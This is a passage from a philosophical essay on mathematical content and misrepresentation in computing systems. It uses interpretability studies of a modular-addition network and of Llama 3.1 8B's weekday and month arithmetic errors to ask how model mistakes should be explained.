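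This affects Egan's mathematical content as well as cognitive content. The calculator that someone dropped in water made a mistake if it computes addition, but not if it computes a function that is like addition except when the calculator is wet. In her reply to Matthen, Egan says that any physical system computes a mathematical function "only under idealization". If theorists choose the simpler function only because they find it easier to understand, the theory proper depends on the kind of preference she criticizes in Shea's account.

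Geiger and colleagues offer Egan a better reason, which is that a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can do Premack's task with shapes and faces. If she uses the simple algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also manage the task with arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that her internal state represents sameness only for a limited range of things. A list of her past answers, even with every mistake included, doesn't predict how she will do with arrows.

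Prediction doesn't always favour the simpler description. For the network that memorized wrong answers, "it adds" and "it adds, except for these listed pairs" make the same predictions about new pairs, but the second also fits the old ones. Interventions are more informative here. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons whose weights looked least like waves, the network lost the memorized answers but could still add. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, it kept the memorized answers but could no longer add. The best description therefore has two parts, one for adding and one for the exceptions. We can say the second part overrides a correct sum, which is a purely mathematical error.

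### A wrong weekday

Language models also make mistakes about things in the world, such as days of the week. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gets 92 per cent of weekday questions right when the number of days is seven or fewer. Most of its errors on questions about weekdays, months and hours occur when the answer goes past the end of the cycle.

Suppose that the model says that five days after Friday is Tuesday, when the right answer is Wednesday. If Monday is 1, Friday is 5 and the sum should be 10, which corresponds to Wednesday after we subtract 7. The mistake could have happened at any of three stages:

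| What went wrong | Number for Friday | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the day | 4 | 9 | Tuesday |
| Adding | 5 | 9 | Tuesday |
| Converting the sum | 5 | 10 | Tuesday |

Researchers could look for the faulty stage by copying the state after the addition into an ordinary sum and checking whether the model prints 9 or 10. Feucht and colleagues did this with questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of these interventions, the copied state still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in the October example. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, so a conversion fault could plausibly explain the weekday error too.

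If the fault is systematic, the explanations also predict different mistakes on new questions. A fault in converting 10 should also affect the answers for four days after Saturday and six days after Thursday. A fault in reading "Friday" should affect other questions about Friday. A fault in adding 5 and 5 might appear in a question about five hours after 05:00, since the model uses many of the same neurons to add hours. We can make these predictions from the numbers, the words and the causal steps. Saying that an internal state misrepresented Wednesday as Tuesday wouldn't add a prediction, and it would tell us less about where the fault lies.

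We could again write an algorithm with an exception for this question, so that every internal state was correct according to that algorithm. "Tuesday" would still be the wrong answer, because English speakers' use of the names of the days makes it wrong whichever algorithm we prefer. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have contents, and their point about preferring simpler algorithms applies to the states in between.

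Egan can include this use of the names in the ecological component and describe the capacity as answering questions about days. The explanation of the mistake then depends on what words mean to people, but not on what any state of the model represents.
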